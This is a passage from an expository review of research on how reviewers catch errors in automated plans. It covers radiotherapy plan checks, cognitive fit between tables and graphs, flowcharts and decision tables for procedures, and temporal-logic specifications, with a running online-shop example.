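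Most of the physicists complained that the list was too long, and the researchers cut it to 18 items, keeping the items on failures particular to automated planning. They then randomly assigned 14 trainee physicists to review plans with or without the list. The trainees caught 70% of errors with it and 53% without it (p = 0.08). Some trainees in the checklist group dropped out, so those who remained could have been the more diligent ones.

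The shorter list did little to help trainees catch one error, a plan that failed to give the target area its intended dose. None of the eight trainees without a list caught it, and only one of the six with the shorter list did. Half the physicists caught it without a list, and all of them caught it with the longer one. Nealon and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since some target areas are hard to identify on a scan. A checklist item can direct reviewers to the right image, but they still need to be able to interpret it.

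Both groups did best on errors in the isocentre and the reference point. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to the software's plan report, which displays both clearly. They measured detections but not false alarms, so we cannot tell whether the checklists also made reviewers more likely to reject plans in general.

### When the values are hard to compare

False alarms mattered a great deal in a later study of the same software. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested what happens when someone fills in the form incorrectly. They generated plans for 20 prostate patients, using incorrect entries for five. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy (gray, the unit of dose) where the clinic's standard was 60. Four had a margin of 3 mm around the target, where the standard for the prostate was 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm elsewhere.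 One of these plans had both errors. Five physicists reviewed all the plans with the standards in front of them, but without the completed forms.

No reviewer flagged a correct prescription as wrong. The paper reports an 80% detection rate for incorrect prescriptions, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts of four of five physicists in the first round and three of five in the second. By either measure, most reviewers noticed the discrepancy between 66 and 60.

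The physicists did much worse on margins. Two never commented on them and missed every error. The other three found all four wrong margins, but they also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct ones. With the adjustment for perfect scores described earlier, their d′ values are roughly 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Four flawed plans are far too few for precise estimates, but the physicist with the lowest value hardly distinguished good margins from bad ones, despite finding every error.

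The margin was hard to check because the plan does not display it as a number, even though it has a specific correct value, which the account above suggests should make it easy. Physicists had to measure the gap between two irregular three-dimensional outlines, or redraw the margin in different software, which produces slightly different shapes. The rest of the plan contained no sign of the error, because the software had aimed the beams at the target it was given and the plan met its dose goals for that target. The shortfall appeared only when the researchers evaluated the same plans against the correct margins. The median dose covering 98% of the prostate target then fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

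Court and colleagues tried two changes of presentation. In one, they added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each target in the second ten plans, so that the name showed whether the margin was standard. They concluded that this made no difference, possibly because reviewers did not expect to find margin information in a name. Two of the three physicists who checked margins did raise fewer false alarms in this round (from 4 to 2 and from 7 to 4, out of eight), but the patients were different and the reviewers had had more practice.

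They then returned to the first ten plans and added a reference outline 5 mm outside the tumour area, which didn't help either. Since 5 mm is not the correct margin for the prostate in any direction, reviewers still had to judge whether a small discrepancy was acceptable. One physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them in this round, after the subject had come to his or her attention. A checklist item would presumably have had the same effect, and might also have added to the false alarms.

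### What automated checkers leave to people

If specific checklist items work by prompting a comparison between two recorded values, software can make that comparison. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that software could detect 29% of the detectable events in their institution's records and 64% of those in an international database.

Semeniuk and Wroe's tool compares over fifty values between the planning software and the clinic's records in about ten seconds. They ran it on 463 plans before the physicist's review and found errors, mostly minor, in 48.6%. In a separate set of 159 plans that physicists had already approved, 37.1% had errors. Because the two sets contained different plans, the drop is not a detection rate, and some physicists may have let trivial errors pass. Many of the errors were simple mismatches, such as a type of imaging on the schedule that the doctor had not prescribed.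 Reviewers evidently often miss these when they have dozens of values to check.

The checks the tool leaves to the physicist include the quality of the outlines, whether the plan reflects the doctor's intent, and whether the planner used the correct scan. Nobody caught the wrong scan in the mock charts. Automation therefore takes over the checks where checklists help most and leaves the physicist with the kind where the Toronto nurses caught no errors.

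*Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* (Fan, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 30 machine settings from normal plans, so that it gives unusual plans a high score. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch every anomalous plan, and the model then also flagged about 10% of normal plans. Their full collection had 558 normal plans and 18 anomalous ones. At those proportions, a physicist would get about 56 false warnings along with the 18 real ones. A plan with too small a margin might well have ordinary machine settings and trigger no warning. Fan and colleagues tested the model alone and did not test whether physicists catch more errors with its help.

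## Graphs and tables for different kinds of judgment

The radiotherapy physicists found a wrong dose, printed as a number, easier to spot than a wrong margin, drawn as a gap between outlines. Since the 1970s, business researchers have studied whether people make better decisions from a table or a graph of the same figures, which is a simpler version of this problem. Their participants answered set questions about sales, costs or bank accounts and did not look for faults in a plan. But many plans contain figures, and the main theory from this work suggests which errors reviewers are likely to miss in each display.

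### Conflicting results before 1991

Early experiments disagreed about whether graphs help people under time pressure. *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation* (Speier, Vessey and Valacich, 2003) summarises two from 1985. In Schwartz and Howell's experiment, people did better with graphs than with numbers when time was short, and equally well with both when it was not. In Benbasat and Dexter's, tables and graphs gave equal accuracy even under a time limit.

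Combining the studies did not settle whether graphs or tables are better. *The Effects of Modes of Information Presentation on Decision-Making* (Montazemi and Wang, 1988) reviewed 24 studies and pooled the results of 16. Bar charts were slightly better than tables for precision, which is unexpected if tables are best suited to exact figures. The difference between line graphs and tables depended moderately on the task. Another review from that time, *Graphics and managerial decision making*, found only partial support for the common belief that managers make better decisions with graphs.

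Some researchers blamed the many differences between experiments, such as the difficulty of the decision and the time allowed, more than poor design. *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach* (Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen, 1998) describes how this led the field to look for a theory.

### How a display can fit a question

Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991. Cognitive fit is the match between how a display presents information and the kind of judgment the reader has to make. Vessey argued that the earlier experiments had conflicting results because their participants were asked different kinds of question.

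A symbolic question asks for exact values, such as the sales in the first quarter of 1995. A spatial question asks about a relationship across the data, such as how the sales trends in 1995 and 1996 compare. Christiaens and colleagues class comparing two values as symbolic and comparing two trends as spatial.

The theory runs as follows:

1. The display suggests a way of working. People look up values in a table and calculate with them, whereas they judge the heights and slopes of a graph by eye.
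2. The question also calls for one of these ways of working.
3. The reader forms a mental picture of the problem from the display and the question together. If both call for the same way of working, the picture is consistent and she can answer directly.
4. If they differ, she has to convert one into the other, for example by estimating numbers from the heights on a graph. This takes time and can introduce errors. Alternatively, she can keep to the way of working that the display suggests and accept a rougher answer.

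Vessey's own account, which TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes, is that with a good match there is "no need to transform the mental representation".

The greater worry in plan review is that the reader may never attempt the conversion. Christiaens and colleagues cite research showing that decision makers tend to use only the information displayed, in the form shown, and often ignore anything they would have to convert.

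### One plan, two displays

Suppose the shop owner asks a program to plan a redesign of her website, with one step a week for eight weeks. She can set aside $1,000 a week and cannot borrow. The program gives her this table:

| Week | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite the product descriptions | $600 |
| 2 | Photograph the products | $900 |
| 3 | Buy a licence for the new shop software | $1,400 |
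| 4 | Pay a designer for the new pages | $1,900 |
| 5 | Move the customer accounts to the new software | $1,300 |
| 6 | Test the payment system | $500 |
| 7 | Train the shop assistant | $400 |
| 8 | Advertise the new site | $700 |

The program could instead draw a graph with two lines, one for the total spent so far and one for the total set aside so far.

"What does step 4 cost?" is a symbolic question. The owner can read the answer, $1,900, directly from the table, but with the graph she has to estimate the height of the spending line at weeks 3 and 4 and subtract.

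Whether spending exceeds savings halfway through the plan is a spatial question. On the graph, the spending line rises above the savings line in week 4 and stays above it until week 7. The error is harder to see in the table, because each cost looks reasonable and the total of $7,700 is below the $8,000 she will have saved. To find it, she has to add the first four costs and compare the sum, $4,800, with the $4,000 she will have by then. A week later she will be $1,100 short.

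A different error is hard to see on the graph. Suppose the licence costs $1,440, and the supplier rejects the payment of $1,400, so the installation cannot go ahead. On a graph 10 cm high that covers $8,000, the missing $40 is half a millimetre. The owner could catch the error in the table by comparing the figure with the supplier's price list.

A table with two more columns, for the running totals of spending and savings, would also expose the overspend, because she could compare two numbers in each row. The extra columns contain nothing she could not have worked out herself, but they save her the work, which is the distinction Larkin and Simon draw. So an experiment that compares a graph of running totals with a table of separate costs is partly testing the effect of doing the addition for the reader.

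### Testing the match

Vessey and Galletta tested the theory in *Cognitive Fit* (1991) with 128 MBA students, using two identical designs that measured each student repeatedly. The students saw a year of bank deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table, then answered spatial or symbolic questions. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces the materials.

The students did much better on the symbolic questions when the display matched the question. Vessey and Galletta do not claim as large a gain for spatial questions, so the experiment best supports using tables when people need exact values. Matching the students' skills to the display or the question added little. The students preferred tables to graphs and symbolic questions to spatial ones. The researchers concluded that giving managers the displays they want would not help them much, and that designers should choose displays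 to suit the task.

Their questions were short. Speier and colleagues added harder tasks and interruptions. They randomly assigned 136 undergraduates in a production management course to tables or graphs, with or without interruptions. Each student did four tasks:

- The simple symbolic task was to read values from a six-month capacity plan and add or subtract them.
- The simple spatial task was to identify trends in the plan.
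- The complex symbolic task was to rank possible sites for a facility by cost, which took up to 30 pieces of information and 18 calculations.
- The complex spatial task was to choose production levels for four products so as to keep costs as low as possible.

During each task, a message appeared four times announcing that the student's manager wanted another job done immediately. The students had no time limit but could earn up to $10 for being fast and accurate. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage of the best possible answer.

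| Task | Table, no interruptions | Graph, no interruptions | Table, interruptions | Graph, interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic | 75% | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Simple spatial | 66% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Complex symbolic | 83% | 68% | 68% | 73% |
| Complex spatial | 50% | 60% | 40% | 48% |

Most of these differences are in the direction the theory predicts. The exception is the complex symbolic task, where the table's 15-point advantage disappeared when the students were interrupted, as Speier and colleagues had predicted. Ranking the sites from a table takes a lot of concentration, and readers who can't sustain it judge by eye instead, which works better with a graph. Interrupted students with tables also found the amount of information more overwhelming than the other three groups did. Someone who approves plans between other jobs is probably closer to the interrupted group.

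The times fit the theory less well. On average, students with graphs finished sooner in all eight comparisons, including the symbolic ones, where the theory predicts that tables are faster. On the simple symbolic task without interruptions, students with graphs took 155 seconds and students with tables took 176. Speier and colleagues nevertheless counted their prediction for this task as supported because interruptions did not change the gap between the formats, although that test does not address which format was faster.

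In theory, a poor match between task and format takes more effort, which makes answers slower and less accurate, but few researchers had measured effort. Bačić and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, gave 68 business students four tasks each, using tables and graphs with equally detailed data, and asked how hard they had worked. A good match reduced reported effort only on the complex tasks, by a little under 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The p-values, about 0.03, appear to come from one-sided tests, so this is fairly weak evidence.

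Students who reported more effort took longer but were not less accurate. This may be because a badly matched display makes the work harder, but people who work harder also make fewer careless mistakes.

### Reviews of the theory

Bačić and Henry also reviewed more than 50 papers that used the theory. Many supported it, some did not, and the results for complex tasks ranged from partial support to contradiction.

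Eberhard's (2021) count in *The effects of visualization on judgment and decision-making* is more favourable. Of the 133 articles reviewed, nine tested whether the effect of a display depends on the type of question, and Eberhard lists all nine as support. That somewhat overstates the case. Bačić and Henry describe one of the nine, a 2006 experiment by Speier, as giving only partial support. In another, *Visualisation of data in management accounting reports*, Hirsch, Seubert and Sohn (2015) found that supplementary graphs improved managers' judgments, but they also presented their results as illustrating the limits of the theory. The count also gives all nine studies equal weight, though their samples ranged from 7 to 170 people.

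Eberhard found mixed results on whether visual displays generally make decisions more accurate, including several studies of financial judgment in which graphs were no better than tables.

Eberhard lists eight studies that measured confidence, and visual displays raised it in six. Accuracy sometimes rose too, but not always. Tang and colleagues (2014) found that visual displays made students more confident but no more accurate in financial decisions. In a survey of 85 practitioners, an attractive diagram of a security problem raised confidence without changing the decision. In the two studies where confidence fell, the displays showed how uncertain the information was. A graph of a plan could therefore make a reviewer more confident in her approval without helping her find more errors.

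The newest review, in Wellman's *Two Papers Exploring Cognitive Fit Theory and Data Visualization in Accounting* (2026), covers research from 1991 to 2025 and finds that researchers have paid little attention to differences between types of graph, readers' spatial ability or interactive displays. Wellman then compared horizontal bars with vertical columns on a dashboard. The format had little direct effect, but people with better spatial ability were consistently faster and more accurate. Because bars and columns are so similar, this result is little help in comparing graphs with tables.

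### Objections to the theory

Vessey devised the theory to explain existing results, so its agreement with those results does not test it. There is also a risk that researchers will call a question spatial because people with graphs did better on it. Defenders can point to experiments such as the one with interruptions, in which the researchers classified the tasks and wrote down their predictions in advance.

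Even so, the predictions for complex tasks allow many outcomes. Speier and colleagues expected tables to work better than graphs on the complex symbolic task without interruptions, and graphs to work as well as tables or better with interruptions. They did not specify how hard a task must be, or how severe the interruptions, before graphs catch up. Only a clear lead for tables among the interrupted students would have contradicted the predictions.

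Classifying questions outside the laboratory is also hard. Christiaens and colleagues tried it with about 15 decisions that staff at a chemical company made about quality. Some were easy to classify. Deciding whether to unload a delivery means comparing test results with a standard, which calls for a table, and deciding whether to renegotiate with a supplier means looking for fluctuations over time, which calls for a graph. Others combined several kinds of question, and the best display could change if a decision became urgent. The dissertation *Cognitive Fit in Visualizing Big Data* proposes measuring fit from people's eye movements. That could help label questions, if researchers choose the labels before scoring the answers.

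Complex tasks that mix both kinds of question pose a more serious difficulty for plan review. *The influence of presentation formats on information processing*, a report of research in progress, objects that the complex spatial task in Speier's 2006 experiment required students to find the cheapest production plan, which takes both exact calculation and recognizing patterns. The last row of the table above has the same problem, because the 2003 experiment also involved finding the cheapest production plan.

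In the study behind this objection, 42 MBA students managed a restaurant for 17 simulated weeks, with the data in graphs, tables or both. They were allowed to use spreadsheets and had no time limit. Those with graphs mostly looked for patterns, and those with tables mostly calculated. Students who calculated made higher profits (p < 0.001), though better students may have been more inclined to calculate. Those able to use a spreadsheet made their own graphs from the tables, but people cannot easily recover exact values from a graph.

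A defender can reply that a complex task breaks down into simple questions, each with a display that suits it. Christiaens and colleagues took this approach, though it still requires someone to know what the questions are. It works reasonably well for the redesign plan, where the owner could have the table and the graph side by side.

Perkhofer and Lehner, in *Expanding the Theory of Cognitive Fit*, argue that the theory poorly predicts results for individual users because it ignores differences between people. Vessey and Galletta's finding that skills added little partly answers this, but it concerns skill in solving problems with tables and graphs, not knowledge of the subject. Among the production management students, those who knew more about the subject were faster and more accurate.

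### Errors that nobody asks about

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what to work out, then measured their speed and accuracy. Nobody tells a plan reviewer to check, for example, whether spending exceeds the budget in week 4. If the program's designers had thought of that question, they could have put it on a checklist or had the software answer it.

Cognitive fit may explain why a reviewer struggles to answer a question she asks herself as she reads, as with the radiotherapy margins, where physicists had to get an exact value from a shape. It does not explain why a reviewer never asks the question, like the two physicists who ignored the margins.

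The display may influence which questions come to mind. Vessey and Galletta found that the display affected their students' mental picture of the problem more than the students' understanding of the task did. People in the restaurant experiment also tended to work in the way their display suggested. An owner with the table might therefore think about whether each price is right, while an owner with the graph might think about when the money runs out.

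Experimenters could put wrong prices and overspending into a set of plans, give reviewers a table, a graph or both, and ask only whether they approve. If the display guides what reviewers check, those with tables should find more of the wrong prices and those with graphs more of the overspending. If reviewers mostly decide for themselves what to check, the display should affect how long they take more than which errors they find. A graph whose spending and budget lines nearly touch might also make people reject plans that are within budget.

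Neither display would help much with the redesign plan's other error, which is moving the customer accounts in week 5 without first copying the database. Leaving out that step lowers the total and the spending line, so the plan looks slightly better in both displays.

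## Prose, flowcharts, decision tables and code for describing procedures

A plan whose steps depend on conditions can also omit instructions for a situation that may arise. Only some formats leave a visible gap where the missing case should be.

### One missing case in four formats

The owner of the online shop asks a program how to handle returned goods, and it produces this procedure:

> Refund items bought at full price in the last 30 days. After 30 days, repair a full-price item if it is faulty, and otherwise refuse the return. Refuse sale items unless they are faulty. Exchange a faulty sale item bought in the last 30 days.

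The right action depends on three yes/no conditions: whether the item was on sale, whether it is faulty, and whether the customer bought it in the last 30 days. These give eight cases, and the procedure covers all of them except a faulty sale item bought more than 30 days ago.

The "unless" makes this hard to notice, because it exempts faulty sale items from refusal without saying what happens to them. The last sentence seems to settle this, but it covers only recent purchases. A quick reader may conclude that the shop accepts every faulty item. To be sure that nothing is missing, the owner would have to list the eight cases herself and match each one to a sentence.

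A flowchart shows the same procedure as questions joined by lines:

```
                      On sale?
                  no /        \ yes
        Last 30 days?          Faulty?
         yes /   \ no         no /   \ yes
       REFUND   Faulty?     REFUSE   Last 30 days?
              yes /  \ no             yes /
            REPAIR   REFUSE         EXCHANGE
```

Every question should have two exits, but the question at the bottom right has only one. The owner could spot the missing exit without knowing anything about returns, but only if whoever drew the chart made the date of purchase a question. A box that read "Exchange if bought in the last 30 days" would make the gap as hard to see as it is in the prose.

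A decision table lists the combinations of conditions and gives the action for each:

| On sale? | Faulty? | Last 30 days? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Refund |
| No | Yes | No | Repair |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refund |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exchange |

The blank cell is hard to miss. But each new condition doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions would need 1,024, and authors often merge rows to save space. Here, a recent full-price item gets a refund whether or not it is faulty, so refunds need only one row. With all such rows merged, the table would have five rows and no blank. The owner could still find the gap by counting the cases covered. Two rows would cover two cases each and three would cover one each, for a total of seven instead of eight.

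Finally, the procedure as short code:

```
if full_price:
    if last_30_days:       refund
    else if faulty:        repair
    else:                  refuse
else:
    if not faulty:         refuse
    else if last_30_days:  exchange
```

The second half has no final "else" to cover the missing case, which a programmer might notice but the owner probably would not. A programmer might also have begun the code with a default, such as "refuse", that applies unless a later line changes it. The code would then look complete, but it would wrongly turn away the customer with the six-week-old faulty item.

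Few experiments on these formats have tested whether people can find a missing case. Most measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions about what a procedure does. Reviewers must be able to answer such questions before they can judge whether the procedure is right.

### Flowcharts in addition to code, and instead of it

Programmers once routinely drew flowcharts to document their work. In *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming*, Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues (1977) reported five experiments in which people wrote, read, debugged or modified programs with or without a detailed flowchart. They found no statistically significant difference. A detailed flowchart contains much of the same information as the code, so someone who has the code may gain little from it.

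Shneiderman's later paper, *Control flow and data structure documentation*, supports this reading. Participants took a comprehension test on a 223-line program, using different kinds of documentation. Some documents described the program's control flow (the order of its steps and the branches it takes), and others described how it organised its data. The data descriptions helped more, whether they were text or diagrams, so for this program the documentation's content mattered more than its format.

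Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, reached a more favourable conclusion about flowcharts. He had noticed that his students overwhelmingly preferred them to pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in structured, near-English text. His experiment used flowcharts in place of pseudocode rather than alongside it. As Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues describe the task in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, programming students looked at some conditional logic, then answered questions about which conditions would trigger a given action. They were faster and more accurate with flowcharts, for both simple and complex logic. Two other experiments with programming students, from 1986 and 1987, had similar results.

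Scanlan thought that flaws in the earlier research might have hidden the advantage of flowcharts, but his own experiment was narrow. Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, objected that none of the three test algorithms contained a loop (a part that repeats), so Scanlan had tested only a restricted aspect of real programs. This is a fair objection for software documentation, but it matters less for procedures like the returns procedure, which has many conditions but no loops.

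Bill Curtis and his colleagues ran a broader comparison in 1989 with professional programmers, who used nine documentation formats to understand, write, debug and modify programs. The formats combined three ways of expressing each step (ordinary prose, a restricted language like pseudocode, or symbols) with three layouts (a sequence, a branching diagram or a hierarchy). According to Blackwell and colleagues, prose was the worst for most tasks, and the restricted language and symbols were about equally good. The branching layout, the closest to a flowchart, helped with some tasks that depended on control flow. On most tasks, restricted language in a plain sequence did at least as well as any other format.

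These results conflict less than they seem to. Flowcharts help people trace which conditions lead to which action, especially when the alternative is text and the readers are students. But programming involves much more than that, and, as Blackwell and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that flowcharts help with all of it. Prose does worst, and it is also the format in which the owner would have the most trouble finding the missing case.

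### Matching the notation to the question

Flowcharts and text are not the only contrast. Two pieces of text can also present the same logic in ways that suit different questions. The code above starts from the conditions and arrives at an action. The same procedure can start from the actions:

```
refund:    if full price & last 30 days
repair:    if full price & faulty & not last 30 days
exchange:  if sale & faulty & last 30 days
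refuse:    if not faulty & (sale or not last 30 days)
```

A forward question, such as "What happens to a sale item in working order?", goes from conditions to an action. It is easy to answer from the nested code, because the reader follows the conditions down to the result. A backward question, such as "Which items does the shop refuse?", goes from an action to its conditions. The answer is in the last line of the list of actions, whereas a reader of the nested code has to find both "refuse" lines and work back up from each.

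Thomas Green, a psychologist who studied programming, found in 1977 that the nested form was relatively better for forward questions. In 1984, he and David Gilmore showed that the other form was relatively better for backward ones. They proposed the match-mismatch hypothesis, which holds that people do best when the structure of the notation matches the information they need. This is similar to cognitive fit, but it concerns how a notation arranges information, not just whether it uses numbers or pictures.

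The hypothesis implies that neither format suits everything a reviewer usually needs to check. To find the missing case, the owner has to ask a forward question about a faulty sale item bought six weeks ago, so the nested form should suit her better. The list of actions would mislead her, because its four lines all look complete and nothing shows that a fifth is missing. But the list is better for checking whether the shop refuses too many returns.

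### Diagrams that people read more slowly than text

By the late 1980s, programmers could write whole programs as diagrams in languages such as LabVIEW, which engineers use to control instruments. Green and Marian Petre tested LabVIEW in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992), which builds on an experiment they published with Rachel Bellamy in 1991. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997) describes the design in detail.

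Five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW answered 16 forward and backward questions about small sets of conditions. Half the questions used text, in the two forms shown above. The other half used LabVIEW's two diagrams:

- "Gates" is a wiring diagram. Conditions are on the left, actions are on the right, and lines run between them through symbols for AND, OR and NOT.
- "Boxes" puts each condition inside another, with a switch the reader clicks to change it from true to false and see what follows.

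Participants took about twice as long with the diagrams, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample (p = 0.002). Errors were rare in every format. Matching the notation to the question helped, but less than the researchers had expected.

In another part of the study, participants judged whether two programs shown side by side were the same. According to Arab's (2017) summary of the paper, they were fastest with two pieces of text and slowest with two diagrams. Green and Petre attributed this to "knots", places where a diagram's structure is tangled but the text's is not.

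Kiper and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine experienced programmers who hardly knew LabVIEW.

| Format | Average response time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates diagram | 193 seconds | 82 |
| Boxes diagram | 107 seconds | 51 |
| Nested text | 67 seconds | 37 |
| List of actions | 57 seconds | 19 |

The researchers left out a tenth programmer who had extraordinary trouble, particularly with the diagrams. Including him would have made the diagrams look even worse. Unfamiliarity with LabVIEW doesn't explain the whole gap, since Green and Petre found a gap among people who used the language.

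These are measures of speed, and a slow reader may still find every error. But a reviewer who needs three minutes to work out one set of conditions is unlikely to do it for all of them. The boxes diagram also shows only one branch at a time, so the owner would find a missing case only if she happened to set the switches to that combination.

Petri nets, in which tokens move between circles to show what happens next, did no better than LabVIEW's diagrams. In 1993, Moher and colleagues reused Green's experimental design to test three versions of Petri nets. Two did worse than the equivalent text, and the third was not significantly different from it.

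### Layout, size and practice

Some of the trouble with diagrams is easy to fix. Participants in the replication complained that they could not follow the lines in the gates diagram, especially where they crossed. Kiper and colleagues changed the software so that clicking on an action or a condition coloured the lines attached to it. A second group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version, against 193 for the first group with the original. The second group was also about 13% faster overall, and adjusting for that raises their average to 104 seconds. The change therefore cut the time by almost half, though the diagram was still slower than either text format.

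Kiper and colleagues also tested engineers, technical managers and others who work with technology but do not program regularly. This group was also slower with diagrams than with text, but the slowdown was proportionally smaller than for programmers (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that programmers do well with text partly because they have spent years reading it.

Petre and Green argue that reading diagrams also takes training. They observed that expert electronics designers read circuit diagrams consistently and used the grouping of parts on the page. The newer LabVIEW programmers changed strategy in the middle of a task and seemed not to notice the grouping. A well-drawn diagram may therefore not help a reader who has not learned what its layout means. Engineers who already know circuit diagrams could be an exception. A 1995 report on more than 40 projects credited LabVIEW and a similar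 language with better communication between developers and customers, who were engineers and scientists. But these were enthusiastic accounts by users of the languages, not controlled comparisons.

It is hard to predict who will read diagrams well. Chattratichart and Kuljis found in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture* (2001) that first-year students' scores on a standard path-finding test did not predict how well they understood diagrams of programs. Of eleven facts about the students' backgrounds, including previous experience with flow diagrams, only an interest in construction toys such as Lego helped to predict their accuracy. When the students were grouped into four levels of accuracy, the groups differed by only 0.4 points on a five-point scale of interest in these toys, so I wouldn't choose plan reviewers on this basis.

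Diagram size may explain some of the conflicting results, according to the same paper. In one experiment, 21 students answered questions about short flow diagrams that mostly fitted on the screen. Forward and backward questions took them about equally long, contrary to the match-mismatch hypothesis. In another, 60 students had to scroll through longer diagrams, and backward questions took significantly longer in all five layouts, as the hypothesis predicts. Chattratichart and Kuljis think a good layout can make up for a mismatch only when the reader can see the whole diagram at once. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

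Lack of space also affects the people who write procedures. *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983) reports an experiment in which software designers wrote detailed designs either as flowcharts or in a structured text notation. The text designs were significantly better and more detailed. The flowcharts contained more abbreviations and other ways of saving space. Designers may therefore leave details out of a flowchart, and a reviewer would have no way of telling this from the chart.

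### Business process diagrams

Companies use process models, which are diagrams similar to flowcharts, to show how something like an order or an insurance claim passes from one person to the next. Researchers have studied these diagrams more than program flowcharts. In *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models*, Figl (2017) examines what can make them hard to understand. The review covers 40 studies that objectively measured how well people understood the diagrams, and seven on how well people felt they understood them or which ones they preferred.

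An eye-tracking study, *How visual cognition influences process model comprehension* (2017), found that how people looked at a diagram explained much of how long they took and how efficiently they worked. It concludes that researchers should pay less attention to the traits of the diagram and the reader, and more to how hard the question is. This fits the flowchart experiments, in which the same diagram could be good or bad depending on the question.

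Understanding a diagram is only part of checking it. The owner could correctly answer any question about what the returns flowchart contains and still approve it with the gap. Comprehension studies are most useful to reviewers for ruling out formats, because people who cannot work out from a diagram what a procedure does are unlikely to notice that it does the wrong thing.

### Checking a robot's rules

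An experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, is the closest to plan review, because participants had to decide whether to accept a set of rules. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation engineers use to state what a robot or other system must do and when. For example, the formula G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Replacing G (for "globally") with F (for "finally") would require z to be below 1.69 only at some moment in that period. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers claiming that people can readily understand such rules and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

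Their own test had 62 participants, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods (the branch of computer science this notation comes from). It used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification, meaning a set of rules that blue's plan had to obey. There were three possible answers:

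- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because blue could obey it and still lose.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a rule says only "reach the flag within 20 moves". The obvious plan is to fetch the flag and carry it home, which wins. But a robot that reaches the flag and stays there also obeys the rule and doesn't win, so the specification is invalid. A reviewer who thinks only of the obvious plan will approve the specification.

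The specifications appeared in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second was an English translation of the formula, with one condition per line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. The third was a decision tree, much like a flowchart.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no statistically significant difference. However, the paper does not give the accuracy for each format, and scores this low leave little room for one format to stand out, so one of them may still have a modest advantage. Participants tended to prefer the English version, though it did not detectably help them.

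Participants mostly erred by approving invalid specifications. They approved valid specifications more often than they rejected them, but did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would explain why the format mattered so little. The formula, the English text and the decision tree all give the same rules, but the participant still has to think of a plan that obeys them and loses. Similarly, an owner reading the returns procedure as prose has to think of the missing case. The full decision table exposes that gap because it lists every combination of conditions,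 but no table could list every route a robot might take.

Earlier studies also found that trained readers misinterpret formal notation. In one that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a course in formal specification interpreted individual symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations only 63%. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, perhaps because they had only one sequence to consider and two possible answers instead of three, but they too found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

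The need for such checks has grown since then. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that engineers now use language models to translate requirements into this kind of logic, and that these translations need accurate human supervision because the models make mistakes. The paper's method automatically checks whether any behaviour could satisfy a set of requirements. If none could, the result resembles the "no plan can obey it" answer in the game. But a program cannot tell from the formulas alone whether the behaviour they allow is what somebody wanted.

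Siu and colleagues proposed remedies, such as showing people example runs alongside the rules, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of judging one. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with these changes. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that uses examples so that the user doesn't have to read any formula. The program starts with a large set of candidate specifications, sometimes millions, and shows the user particular runs. She says whether each run is acceptable, and the program discards every candidate that conflicts with her answer. In the shop, the program would describe a customer who wants to return a faulty lamp bought on sale six weeks ago, and ask the owner what should happen.

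## Timelines and maps for reviewing automated schedules and routes

Scheduling software often displays schedules as timelines, and route-planning software often draws routes on maps. Timelines make some errors almost impossible to miss, but only errors that involve time.

### What a timeline shows

Suppose the shop owner asks a program to schedule the launch of some new lamps. It proposes five tasks for Monday:

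1. From 9 to 10, the assistant unpacks the lamps.
2. From 10 to 12, the owner photographs them.
3. From 11 to 12, the owner phones the supplier to agree on prices.
4. From 12 to 2, the assistant writes pages about the lamps for the website.
5. From 2 to 3, the assistant emails customers a link to the pages.

The schedule has two errors. The owner has two jobs between 11 and 12, and nobody publishes the new pages, so the link in the email will not work.

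The same schedule as a timeline has a row for each person and a bar for each task, a layout also known as a Gantt chart:

```
           9       10      11      12      1       2       3
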